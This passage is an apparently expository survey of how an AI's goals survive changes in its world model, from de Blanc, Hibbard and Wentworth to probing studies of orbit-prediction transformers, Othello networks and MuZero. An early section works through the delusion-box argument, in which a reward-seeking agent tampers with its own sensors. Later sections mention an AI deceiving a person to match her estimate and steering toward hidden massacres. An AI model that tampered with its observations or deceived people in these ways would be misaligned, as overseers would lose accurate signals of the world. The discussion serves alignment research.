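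De Blanc called his method ad hoc and too slow for large models. The map for the corridor has 20 entries, the number of old states times the number of new ones. A model with only 300 yes-or-no variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the visible universe, so nobody could write down even one column of its map. A practical method would have to match objects or variables instead of complete states. De Blanc left open how to do that, and what to do if the agent gets new sensors, if the two models divide time into steps of different lengths, or if their variables are continuous.

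In a forum discussion of Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one reader thought it was far too early to look for algorithms because choosing an ontology raised so many hard philosophical questions. Another asked why the paper used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetrical. Its penalty is infinite for ruling out something that happens but often mild for expecting something that doesn't, so maps chosen this way tend to spread probability over more outcomes.

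A deeper problem is that the programmers must be able to read the old model to write the utility function. De Blanc pointed out that they can usually read a model they designed, but not necessarily one the agent learned. He imagined that they would define the goal once, in a model they understood, and that before the agent was switched on, a program would translate the goal into every other model it might adopt.

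### Goals about sense data

A simple way to avoid the crisis is to define the agent's goal in terms of its sense data. The possible sequences of sense data stay the same when the agent's model changes, so the goal never needs translating. AIXI's goal of maximizing its reward signal is an example. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them.

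An agent with such a goal has a reason to interfere with the signal. If the diamond maximiser wants its webcam to show diamonds, it can build a machine that takes over the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described this as a delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, summarizes their argument for an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step:

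1. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists. If it exists, using it gives a reward of 1 every time, so using it is worth at least P.
2. Let r be the average reward that the agent can earn honestly if the box exists. Even if honest work would earn the full reward in a world without the box, not using the box is worth at most rP + (1 − P).
3. Using the box is therefore better whenever P is greater than 1/(2 − r).

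If honest work earns 0.8, the agent will use the box once it is more than about 83 per cent sure that the box exists, and it can become arbitrarily sure by exploring.

### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard's proposed remedy is for an agent to learn a model of the world first and then calculate utility from that model. He illustrates this with his dogs. He cannot see them, but he is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He judges their welfare from his model and not from what he currently sees, so a film about happy dogs would not satisfy him.

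The agent chooses the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, which is the one that maximises P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the length of the model in bits. The model contains hidden variables, and z stands for one possible history of their values. The utility of h is then an average over those possibilities:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

The designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned q. Hibbard proposes that the designer write a specification, such as a description, a picture or a name and address, and that the agent search its learned model for something that matches. If the goal is that John Smith should be healthy, the agent has to find John Smith and his health among the model's variables. A chess program can skip this step because its designers already know its whole world. An agent whose designers know nothing about its environment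 can't have such a goal.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the world has three on–off variables and the agent's sensors show two of them. The agent earns a point whenever its action matches the third. The readings run through a cycle of seven steps, which two on–off variables can't produce because they have only four combinations. The agent can therefore infer that a third variable exists, and the specification "the variable that is not observed" refers to it.

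The agent could also overwrite its own sensors. It doesn't, because the world departs from its cycle at random about one step in a hundred, and an agent that stopped observing would lose track of the hidden variable. In the second example, the agent has to predict a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then changes at random. An agent that keeps observing is certain of three steps in four and guesses the other, so it scores (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875 on average, compared with 0.5 for an agent that overwrites its sensors.

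Hibbard says these demonstrations prove nothing about agents in general. Both goals reward the agent for matching a variable it can't affect, so it can do better only by getting better information. He also says that an agent in a perfectly predictable world would have no reason to keep looking once it had learned the rules. The specification may also match nothing in the model, or several things, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching.

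The approach does not remove ontological crises either. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), utility has to depend on the agent's whole history because the model depends on that history. A new observation can therefore change the model, and with it the utility assigned to something that happened years ago.

Arbital suggests similar ways to find diamonds in a learned model. A program could search the model for a pattern, such as things made of three kinds of parts, six of each, with each thing bound to four others like it. If the program ran again after each change in the model, it might keep finding carbon. Or the goal could refer to whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But pictures have several causes, including the camera and the photographer, and the agent might choose the wrong one.

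An agent in doubt could ask its programmers, but it would first need to find them in its model. If it had learned to recognize them as arrangements of atoms, a change in its model of physics might leave it unable to identify them, as with the diamonds. A commenter on the page replied that this makes the problem look harder than it is, because an agent that can learn from experience what "programmer" means can use the same method to update the meaning when its physics changes. The commenter also thought the problem was partly an artefact of the diamond example, because diamonds are so easy to define that people are tempted to write the goal directly into a model.

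### The happiness of ghosts

Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* is about the same mismatch between models, but in the essay the goal belongs to a person and an AI tries to serve it. He describes the person as a textbook Bayesian agent who has a causal model of the world and chooses the action a with the highest expected utility E[u(X) | a]. X stands for all the variables in her model, most of which are latent. The AI sees her actions but not her model.

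The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the world or in the AI's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. Wentworth also asks what "correspond" should mean. Her latent variables feel to the person like real things she can learn about. The AI has to identify which real things these are, if they exist at all.

A variable in her model, such as the luck in the horseshoe, may have no counterpart in the AI's model. If she values the happiness of ghosts and there are none, the AI has nothing to make happy. If it adopted her model to make sense of the goal, it would predict the world badly.

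She may also never have worked out the variable, since she can care about the happiness of people she will never meet, hear of or think about. Suppose her utility is a sum with one term for each of eight billion people. To choose between two actions, she only has to compare the terms that those actions change, perhaps a few dozen. However long the AI observes her choices, it can learn from them only how much she cares about the people whose lives she affects. Armstrong has argued that behaviour alone is consistent with so many utility functions that even an observer who prefers simple explanations could infer the exact opposite of the right one.

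Finally, the data may not determine the variable the goal is about. What looks like a smile may be a grimace, and a woman may want her brother, who disappeared ten years ago, to be living happily even if she never finds out whether he is.

An AI that ignores the difference between what a person values and her estimate of it can do a lot of harm. Wentworth imagines one that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. Some pictures include news coverage of a mass grave, and people rank those worlds low. In other worlds the killing goes unreported, so the pictures don't show it. The AI concludes that people object to reports of massacres, and it steers towards a world where massacres go unreported.

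Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem. They would have to predict the consequences themselves, with limited time and imperfect models, and some actions might not fit their models at all. For example, a thinker from before modern science would have had no way to represent genetic engineering.

### Translation and its limits

Wentworth later gave a partial answer in a theorem with Lorell, which guarantees that, under certain assumptions, a natural latent is a function of any other agent's latents. They apply it to changes of scientific theory as well as to communication between people and machines. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new theory explains everything that connects those parts, any natural latent over them in the old theory is also a function of the new theory's variables. The temperature of a room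 should therefore survive the move from classical to quantum physics, and de Blanc's agent could keep its goal.

The theorem needs agreement only about the two chosen parts, so it can still apply when a new theory replaces an old one because it predicts something else differently. Diamond may qualify too, because you can tell what a stone is made of from either of two chips. The household robot and its owner could probably translate "mug" in this way. But the theorem doesn't show which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world, and Wentworth and Lorell say that finding this out is hard work still to be done.

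The guarantee doesn't cover most of Wentworth's own examples. The householder and the robot don't share two observations that would each reveal whether her missing brother is happy, so his happiness is not redundant across their observations. The robot's model may still contain a usable variable for it, particularly if it models people in general, but the theorem gives no reason to expect one. Ghosts don't exist, so a goal about them refers to nothing that could be translated into the robot's model.

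De Blanc's procedure would still produce a translation, because some map always has the lowest penalty. Suppose the old model has two states, a room with a happy ghost and the same room with a sad one. The two states look alike and never change. The new model has only the room. If the map φ assigns probability q to the happy ghost, the penalty for each action is −log₂ q − log₂(1 − q), which is lowest at q = ½. The translated goal therefore treats the room as having an even chance of containing a happy ghost, whatever the robot does.

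Suppose instead that, in the old model, the ghost is happy exactly when incense is burning. The two models then have the same structure, so the procedure matches them perfectly, and the robot's goal becomes to keep incense burning even though the new model contains no ghost.

### What the person would accept

Demski agreed that different ontologies create the problem but doubted that translation was the right way to think about it. If no good translation exists, he would prefer the AI to notice this rather than settle for the least bad one. His own example is depression. People may treat it as one hidden cause of many symptoms, while many psychologists think it is a set of conditions that reinforce one another. An AI might model those links in detail and have no variable for depression. It should neither persuade people that depression has gone away nor discard its better model to use theirs.

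He proposed that the AI should use models that people themselves believe track the things they care about. Someone may think that a psychiatrist judges depression better than she does, even though she can't follow the psychiatrist's theory. Similarly, she might believe that the AI's estimates are closely related to the true value of a variable in her model. The target has to be the true value of the variable as she understands it, because an AI that aimed to match her estimate could succeed by deceiving her.

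Demski separates this from several related problems. One is that people can't evaluate their own values over the whole world, so someone has to say what a better evaluation would be. Another is that an AI whose goal is "whatever this person values" could satisfy it by changing the person. The AI could instead serve only her current values, but then its goal would change whenever they did.

Demski also thought the ghost example needed strengthening. One could reply that if there are no ghosts, the AI can stop worrying about them, provided it knows how people would change their minds on learning the truth. So he imagined a family who say they are honest, work hard and even refrain from murdering relatives in order to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that there are no ghosts, they would eventually find something else to believe, but they don't now trust that their reaction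 would be a good one. They would want to think it through carefully, perhaps with help, and an AI that just predicted and adopted their first reaction would let them down.

A reader thought this less worrying, because most of what such a family wants doesn't depend on ghosts. They would go on protecting their children even if they had once given ghosts as the reason. Another reader pointed out that people who light incense for ghosts may also do it because their neighbours do, or because they like the smell. If the household robot finds no ghosts, whether it should light the incense depends on which of these reasons the family would still endorse, and they may never have had to consider that.

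## Gravitational force in a model trained to predict orbits

Ghosts have no place in a better model because they don't exist. Gravity does exist, but a model can predict the planets well without a variable for it. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His geometry gave the planets' future positions without explaining them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between every pair of bodies,

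F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is the gravitational constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network trained only to predict orbits would arrive at Newton's force.

### Ten million solar systems

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. For each system, they recorded 1,000 positions of the bodies at regular intervals, which were a week for half of the systems and six months for the other half. Coordinates ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (an AU is the distance from Earth to the sun). The researchers divided this range into 7,000 bins and represented each bin with a symbol. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. It had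 109 million weights and was trained on 20 billion symbols.

On systems not in its training data, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position when both predicted one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at a hundred steps.

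### The inductive bias probe

When examples don't settle a question, a learner still has to generalise somehow, and its inductive bias is the kind of generalisation it tends to make. A learner that extends "green" and not "grue" to new emeralds has an inductive bias towards colour. Vafa and colleagues measure whether a pretrained network has an inductive bias towards a particular world model. In the simplest version, for a world with a limited number of states, the method has five steps:

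1. Choose the world model to test, as a rule φ that assigns a state to every input. For a board game, φ turns a list of moves into the resulting board.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a dataset of 100 examples from these labels.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on the 100 examples and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat this with 100 different datasets.
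5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

No single prediction is wrong for a state that the examples left out. But if the network generalises by state, two inputs with the same state should get the same label in every copy, while two inputs with different states should often get different labels. This gives two scores:

- respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)
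- distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A network that gave every input the same label would score perfectly on the first measure and fail the second. The researchers rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

An orbit's state is a set of continuous numbers (the relative positions, relative velocities and masses), so the researchers used randomly chosen linear functions of the state as labels. They compared the network with an oracle, a simple learner given the true state and fitted to the same examples. If the network generalised by state, pairs of orbits that got similar predictions from the oracle would also get similar predictions from the network. Instead, the network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

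### Five laws of gravity

In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the force on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force vector at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five samples of predictions produced five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends only on the planet's mass, and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and this search could use sines and cosines, so the five results are better read as a sign that the predictions follow no simple law than as laws stored in the network. The same procedure recovered Newton's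 law for all five samples when the predictions came from an oracle that averaged the two labelled examples with the most similar true states. The labels were therefore sufficient for a learner that already had the true state.

Part of the failure comes from missing information about mass. The strength of the force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, but a heavy planet and a light planet on the same orbit move in almost the same way, so the positions in the main dataset reveal almost nothing about that mass. This doesn't explain the poor force vectors, because each planet's forces were scaled so that the largest was 1, which removes the mass. Symbolic regression also gave a wrong law, m₁/eʳ, for a network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion.

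### Boards that allow the same moves

The researchers also applied the probe to Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over each other's discs. They trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, each written as a list of moves. The move each network rated most likely was legal at least 99 per cent of the time.

The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. The same transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore made the network more likely to treat different boards alike.

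Many of the different boards that the network merged allow exactly the same next moves. The score for distinguishing boards was only 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves, compared with 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves, and all five networks showed this gap. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often put discs of the wrong colour on some squares, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the true one.

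Some of the information survived the merging. In a separate test, the researchers trained networks to tell which colour had more discs on the board. The pretrained transformer reached 95.6 per cent accuracy and the untrained one 75.4 per cent, so pretraining had supplied something useful about the board, even though the network tended to generalise by legal moves when trained on 100 examples.

A simpler world shows why merging might be a mistake even for a network that only has to predict. The researchers trained networks on the moves of a walker on a line of five positions, who can step left, step right or stay. Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, and the transformer again distinguished them less well than positions with different moves. But a walker at position 3 can step left twice, and a walker at position 2 can't. A network that lost this difference would make worse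 predictions one step later. (The researchers report that every network's top prediction was legal 100 per cent of the time here, but so is a rule that always predicts "stay".)

### What prediction requires

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) calls a summary of the past predictively sufficient if the next symbol can be predicted from it as well as from the full past. Such a summary must keep every distinction that affects the next symbol but can drop the rest.

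*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a network trained only to predict the next symbol has to keep track of more than that symbol. Its example is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, over and over. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point can't be sure at first which stage the process has reached. The probabilities the observer assigns to the stages are called a belief state.

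After an observer sees 0 and then 1, the next digit must be random, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after 1 and then 0, because the next digit has an even chance of being the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. If the next digit is 0 in both cases, the digit after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A network that merged the two histories because they gave the same prediction would make an avoidable error one step later.

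To test this, the researchers trained small transformers on such processes and fitted a linear map from the networks' internal numbers to the correct belief states. One process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31, so the network had kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction.

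These processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. The researchers expect that in board games or ordinary language, a network would have to compress the belief states to fit them into its internal numbers, and it isn't clear what information would be lost.

Networks also differ in how they store the belief state. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports that transformers trained on walks across a grid first extract the quantity that prediction depends on. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, predicted equally well without extracting that quantity in a separate stage.

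### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, the board determines which continuations are possible, so by Shai and colleagues' argument a good predictor should represent the whole board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) had already found evidence of this in a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves without being shown a board. Small neural networks used as probes could read the contents of the squares from the transformer's activations with high accuracy, while linear probes did poorly. In some situations, editing the activations so that the probes read a different board also changed the moves the transformer predicted.

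A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong labels. The network represented each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes worked well with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". The two sets of labels contain the same information, but converting "mine" into "black" requires reversing the output on every other turn, which a weighted sum can't do.

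Later work confirmed and extended the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe could read the board even from a one-layer transformer, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further evidence from seven language models. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the mechanism as two stages, in which the network updates its representation of the board and then computes the legal moves from it.

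These findings are compatible with the merging that the inductive bias probe detected. The Othello probes show that the network represents the board, and the interventions show that it uses this representation to predict moves. The inductive bias probe shows that fine-tuning on a few examples of a new task does not reliably make the network generalise in terms of the board. Someone who wants to give an agent a goal about the board could therefore read the board with a probe, but should not expect to teach the goal with 100 labelled games.

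### Why gravity adds so little to a forecast

A model that predicts orbits well has to keep all the information that affects the planet's future path, but it does not need a variable for force. Kepler's description uses the ellipse, the period and the planet's place on the ellipse, while Newton's uses the planet's position and velocity and the star's mass. Each can be calculated from the other, so a network that represents either one can predict the whole future of the orbit.

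The dataset favoured Kepler's description. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the bend due to gravity. Earth moves through about 0.12 radians of its orbit in a week, so the bend is about 0.12², or 0.0145 AU. Each of the 7,000 bins is 0.0143 AU wide. Gravity shifts Earth's next weekly position by about one bin, which is no more than the error that rounding the two earlier positions can introduce. For Saturn, the shift is about a hundredth of a bin. With six-month steps, Earth is on the other side of the sun at the next observation, and the formula no longer applies. A network with hundreds of earlier positions can do better by fitting the whole ellipse, which averages out the rounding errors.

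Training adjusts a network's weights only to reduce its prediction error, so it does nothing to build a variable that would not reduce that error. The network also has limited room for the variables that would. Anthropic's "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) studied small networks that had to store more features than they had dimensions. The networks kept only the important features when most features were present at once, but when each feature was rare, they stored more features than they had dimensions, with some interference between them. In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen found that when two features predicted the correct label equally well, a network tended to represent the one that was easier to extract.

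Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, gives an example of a variable with a small effect. Each episode in her simulated environment has a hidden number that sets how strongly one reading depends on the previous one. A model can estimate this number only by accumulating a statistic over the whole episode, which would reduce its total prediction error by about 0.3 per cent. A model trained to predict the next symbol did not represent the number anywhere she looked. When she added a second output that had to predict the number, the model learned to represent it with the same data and the same amount of training. She calls this analysis exploratory, and it covers only one environment.

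Another of her experiments shows that the effect on prediction error does not fully determine what a model stores. She built a variable that a model could learn either from single images or from changes over time, and measured how much the error rose when she removed each source. She expected the model to use the source whose removal raised the error more, but it relied on the images regardless. In borderline conditions, separate training runs on the same data gave different results. Training gives a model no reason to represent a variable that has no effect on prediction error, and the model may still fail to represent one that would reduce it.

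### A shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the force had failed to emerge in the orbit model and what would make it appear. They started with the trained network released by Vafa and colleagues. It represents each of 7,000 coordinate bins with a list of numbers. These lists are random and unrelated at the start of training, so the network has to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It had learned this only roughly. The best linear map from its representations of the bins to their true coordinates had an R² of about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate position, the network can't accurately compute the planet's distance from the sun.

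In a simpler test with waves in one dimension, the error of this map fitted the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^−1.15 × V^1.33,

where D is the number of training symbols and V the number of bins. Halving the number of bins reduced the error by a factor of about 2.5, and doubling the data reduced it by about 2.2. The researchers could also avoid the problem by giving the network continuous coordinates. Its errors then built up quickly as it forecast many steps ahead, but adding a moderate amount of random noise to the training inputs corrected this. With suitable settings, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every size of dataset.

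The force still did not appear clearly until they shortened the network's memory. Newton's equation needs only the last two positions to give the next one, so they trained one network that could see two positions and another that could see 100. They then fitted linear probes to each network and reported the best result from any layer:

| Positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
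|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the short memory could not fit an ellipse from its two points, as the other network could from 100, so it had to compute something equivalent to the force. Its forecasts were also less accurate, because forecasts from a fitted ellipse are less sensitive to noise. A designer who shortens a network's memory to make it compute the force should therefore expect worse forecasts.

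These orbits were simpler than the original ones. Every star had the same mass, and force was measured per unit of the planet's mass, so it depended only on the planet's position. The result shows that a transformer will compute the inverse-square function when its predictions require it, but not whether a transformer can also infer the masses.

A different kind of network also reproduced one of Kepler's laws. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) trained a predictor on simulated positions and velocities and analysed the frequencies in its internal variables. The frequencies scaled as orbit size to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 in Kepler's third law. This result comes from one run that the developers analysed themselves, but it fits the general pattern of networks trained to predict orbits learning the regularities of the paths.

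### Whether the force was there

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the force was in the network all along and that fine-tuning erased it. They repeated the orbit experiment, but instead of retraining the network they froze it and fitted a linear probe to its internal numbers. They compared several methods on 50 sets of orbits that differed from the training data:

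| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| Small neural network as a probe on the frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5 |

The force varies with 1/r², which a weighted sum of coordinates can't calculate. The improvement from 0.45 to 0.91 therefore suggests that the network does much of this calculation itself. Probes did best on its ninth block of layers. In the early layers, only the nonlinear probe could extract the force.

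The researchers also found that fine-tuning had greatly changed the deeper layers. The planet's speed and distance became harder to read from the network, while the masses stayed as readable as before. The fine-tuning data contained only stars of one solar mass. The researchers argue that the network could reduce its error on such narrow data without using the quantities that change along an orbit, and that it lost some of its ability to represent them.

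Fine-tuning can also mislead by making a network appear to represent a quantity it had not learned. In a simulation of a supernova, the networks predicted badly and a probe on a frozen network had an average error of 140 per cent. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced this to 18 per cent, apparently by teaching it the quantity during the test.

The frozen network did not contain a clean version of Newton's law. A symbolic regression on the probe's output gave a 1/r² term plus an unexplained remainder that depends on the distance and the star's mass. The average error was 24.5 per cent, which is large for a network that predicts positions almost perfectly. Testing the same probe on a network with random weights would also help, since any network's layers produce nonlinear functions of the position. Control tasks address the related worry that a probe has learned the answer by itself.

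Three explanations are possible for a variable that a goal needs and fine-tuning fails to find. The variable may be absent, it may be present in a form that is hard to read, or it may be readable but play no part in the network's predictions. Different tests can tell these apart:

| Explanation | Linear probe on the frozen network | Flexible probe on the frozen network | Changing the variable inside the network |
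|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Fails | No better than the same probe on the raw inputs | Nothing to change |
| Hard to read | Fails | Better than the same probe on the raw inputs | Forecasts change, if the network uses the variable |
| Readable but unused | Succeeds | Succeeds | Forecasts stay the same |

A linear probe should also cover all the layers together. In the process with 36 belief states, Shai and colleagues found those states only in all the layers combined, not in any single layer.

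By these tests, the orbit model contained an approximate force that was fairly easy to read at the right depth. Fine-tuning failed to reveal it because the extra training damaged it. It is still unknown whether the model's forecasts depend on the force, because a probe can't show that. The Othello experiments suggest testing this directly by increasing the force that the probe reads and checking whether the predicted path bends more sharply towards the sun. If the network instead predicts by continuing ellipses, as Kepler did, the path might not change at all.

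Large language models provide a clearer example of unused knowledge. Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's coordinates at 450 points in time and the strength of the force at 10 of them. They asked the models to predict the other 440 values without telling them that the values were forces. The models had learned from a lot of text about physics, but most of their predictions were poor.

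Researchers can also make the force easier to learn by changing what the network predicts. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict orbits and also to output physical quantities such as angular momentum, which measures how much a planet is rotating about its star. This improved the forecasts even though the networks did not use the extra output when forecasting. Training networks to predict how their own representation of a planet changes from one step to the next sometimes helped them learn the force from 25 labels per orbit, depending on how they represented positions. The researchers warn that a better readout of a physical quantity does not automatically make long-term forecasts more reliable.

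Engineers may not need the model to represent gravitational force in order to give an agent a goal about it. If the agent has to keep the force on a spacecraft below some limit, its planner can take the predicted positions, calculate the distance r and apply Newton's formula, which adds a few multiplications per step. The force, like the odd number of mugs on the shelf, is then missing from the model but easy to compute. What the network represents matters if nobody knows the formula and the engineers have to teach the goal from examples. Then they should keep the network frozen and fit a probe, since the usual fine-tuning could destroy the representation they are looking for.

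An agent whose goal concerns the force on a planet needs the planet's mass, which the planet's path around the star doesn't reveal. As with the radon, an agent paid to limit that force would need the mass too. Both agents could find it as astronomers do, by watching a moon, since the moon's orbital speed depends on the planet's mass.

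## MuZero and models that keep only what their reward needs

The orbit network could learn little about a planet's mass because mass made almost no difference to the positions it had to predict. A model can leave out far more if its training doesn't require it to predict observations. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced MuZero, which has such a model, in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero trained on Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at all three board games and set a new record for average score on the Atari games.

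### What MuZero learns to predict

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks:

- The representation network turns recent screens or board positions into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers like the household robot's 512.
- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction network takes a hidden state and gives a policy (a probability for each action the program might take next) and a value (the total reward it can expect from there on).

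To choose a move, the program tries out actions inside this model, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. For training, the researchers took a stretch of real play, ran the model five steps forward along the actions that the program had actually chosen, and adjusted all three networks together to reduce

reward error + value error + policy error

at every step. (A penalty on large weights completes the formula.) The target for the reward is the number of points the program scored. The target for the value is the final result in a board game, and in Atari the points from the next several steps plus the search's own estimate of what follows. The target for the policy is how often the search tried each action.

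None of these terms compares the hidden state with the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that the hidden state does not have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. If clouds drift across a game's background and never affect the score, the networks can give every arrangement of clouds the same hidden state. But they may keep some trace of the clouds by accident, because nothing in the training specifically removes it.

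### When two models count as the same

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined what a model of this kind has to get right. Let π be a policy and let v be a function that gives each state s a number. Looking one step ahead gives

T_π v(s) = average of [r + γ × v(s′)],

where π chooses the action in s, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they give the same T_π v for every policy in Π and every function in V. A model that is value equivalent to the real environment may differ from it in any way that these averages don't reveal.

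As the sets grow, fewer models pass the test. If Π contains all policies and V all functions, only a perfect model passes.

The follow-up paper *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) required only that a model give the correct long-run value for each policy in Π. It proved that if a feature of the state never affects these values, the model can have that feature change in any way. It also showed that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on the error in these values.

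### A mug that loses its colour

Suppose the household robot trains with mugs on a table, half of them red and half blue. It can either carry a mug to the cupboard or wait. A mug in the cupboard stays there and earns one point per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that mug is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A mug on the table is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 if the robot carries it to the cupboard now and nothing if it never does.

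Colour makes no difference, so a model with only two states, "table" and "cupboard", gives the right value to every policy that ignores colour. It can give the wrong value to a policy that depends on colour. If the robot carried only red mugs, a red mug on the table would be worth 9 and a blue one 0, and a model would have to record colour to get both values right. But the old reward gives the robot no reason to prefer such a policy.

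The householder now changes the goal so that a red mug in the cupboard still earns one point per step, but a blue one loses a point. The old encoder gives both mugs the same hidden state, so the best the planner can do is give either mug in the cupboard the average score, zero.

Another model would also have passed the original test. It records colour, but it predicts that a mug changes from red to blue, or from blue to red, whenever the robot picks it up. That prediction is false, but it didn't matter while both colours earned the same reward. The three models now disagree about the value of carrying a mug:

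| Mug on the table | Accurate model | Model without colour | Model in which mugs change colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| Blue | −9 | 0 | 9 |

With the accurate model, the robot carries the red mugs, leaves the blue ones and earns 4.5 per mug on average. With the model that lacks colour, it is indifferent and earns about zero. With the third model, it carries only the blue mugs and loses 4.5 per mug on average.

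A probe would find colour in the third model's hidden state, and a researcher might conclude that the model was ready for the new goal. So before engineers give a model a goal about a variable, they should also check how the model predicts that variable will change.

Adding a second goal does not necessarily make a model accurate. This small world has four states and two actions, so there are eight combinations of state and action. For each combination, a model needs three independent probabilities for the next state (the fourth follows because they add up to 1), which gives it 24 free numbers. If the model must get T_π v right for one value function and both actions, each combination has to satisfy one equation, and at most 16 numbers remain free. Getting the new goal's value function right as well leaves at most eight. A third function fixes the rest, provided it isn't a weighted sum of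 the first two and a constant. In a world with a million states, fixing every number this way would take almost a million functions.

### What the narrow model saves

Designers accept this risk because a model that ignores irrelevant features can be smaller. Grimm and colleagues tested this advantage in 2020 on three simple tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. They collected data from random actions and fitted models of limited complexity in two ways. The usual method made the observed transitions as likely as possible, and the other minimized the value-equivalence error. The second method produced better policies, especially when the complexity limit was tight. They also proved that the usual method can miss a value-equivalent model even when one exists within the limit.

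These tests scored each model on the reward it was fitted for, so they measure what a model saves when its goal stays fixed, but not how much worse it does when the goal changes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls such a model a "task-relevant misspecification", meaning that it predicts values correctly even if it predicts observations incorrectly.

### MuZero's model away from its own play

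A value-trained model can also fail when the goal stays the same. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total those actions earned in the real game.

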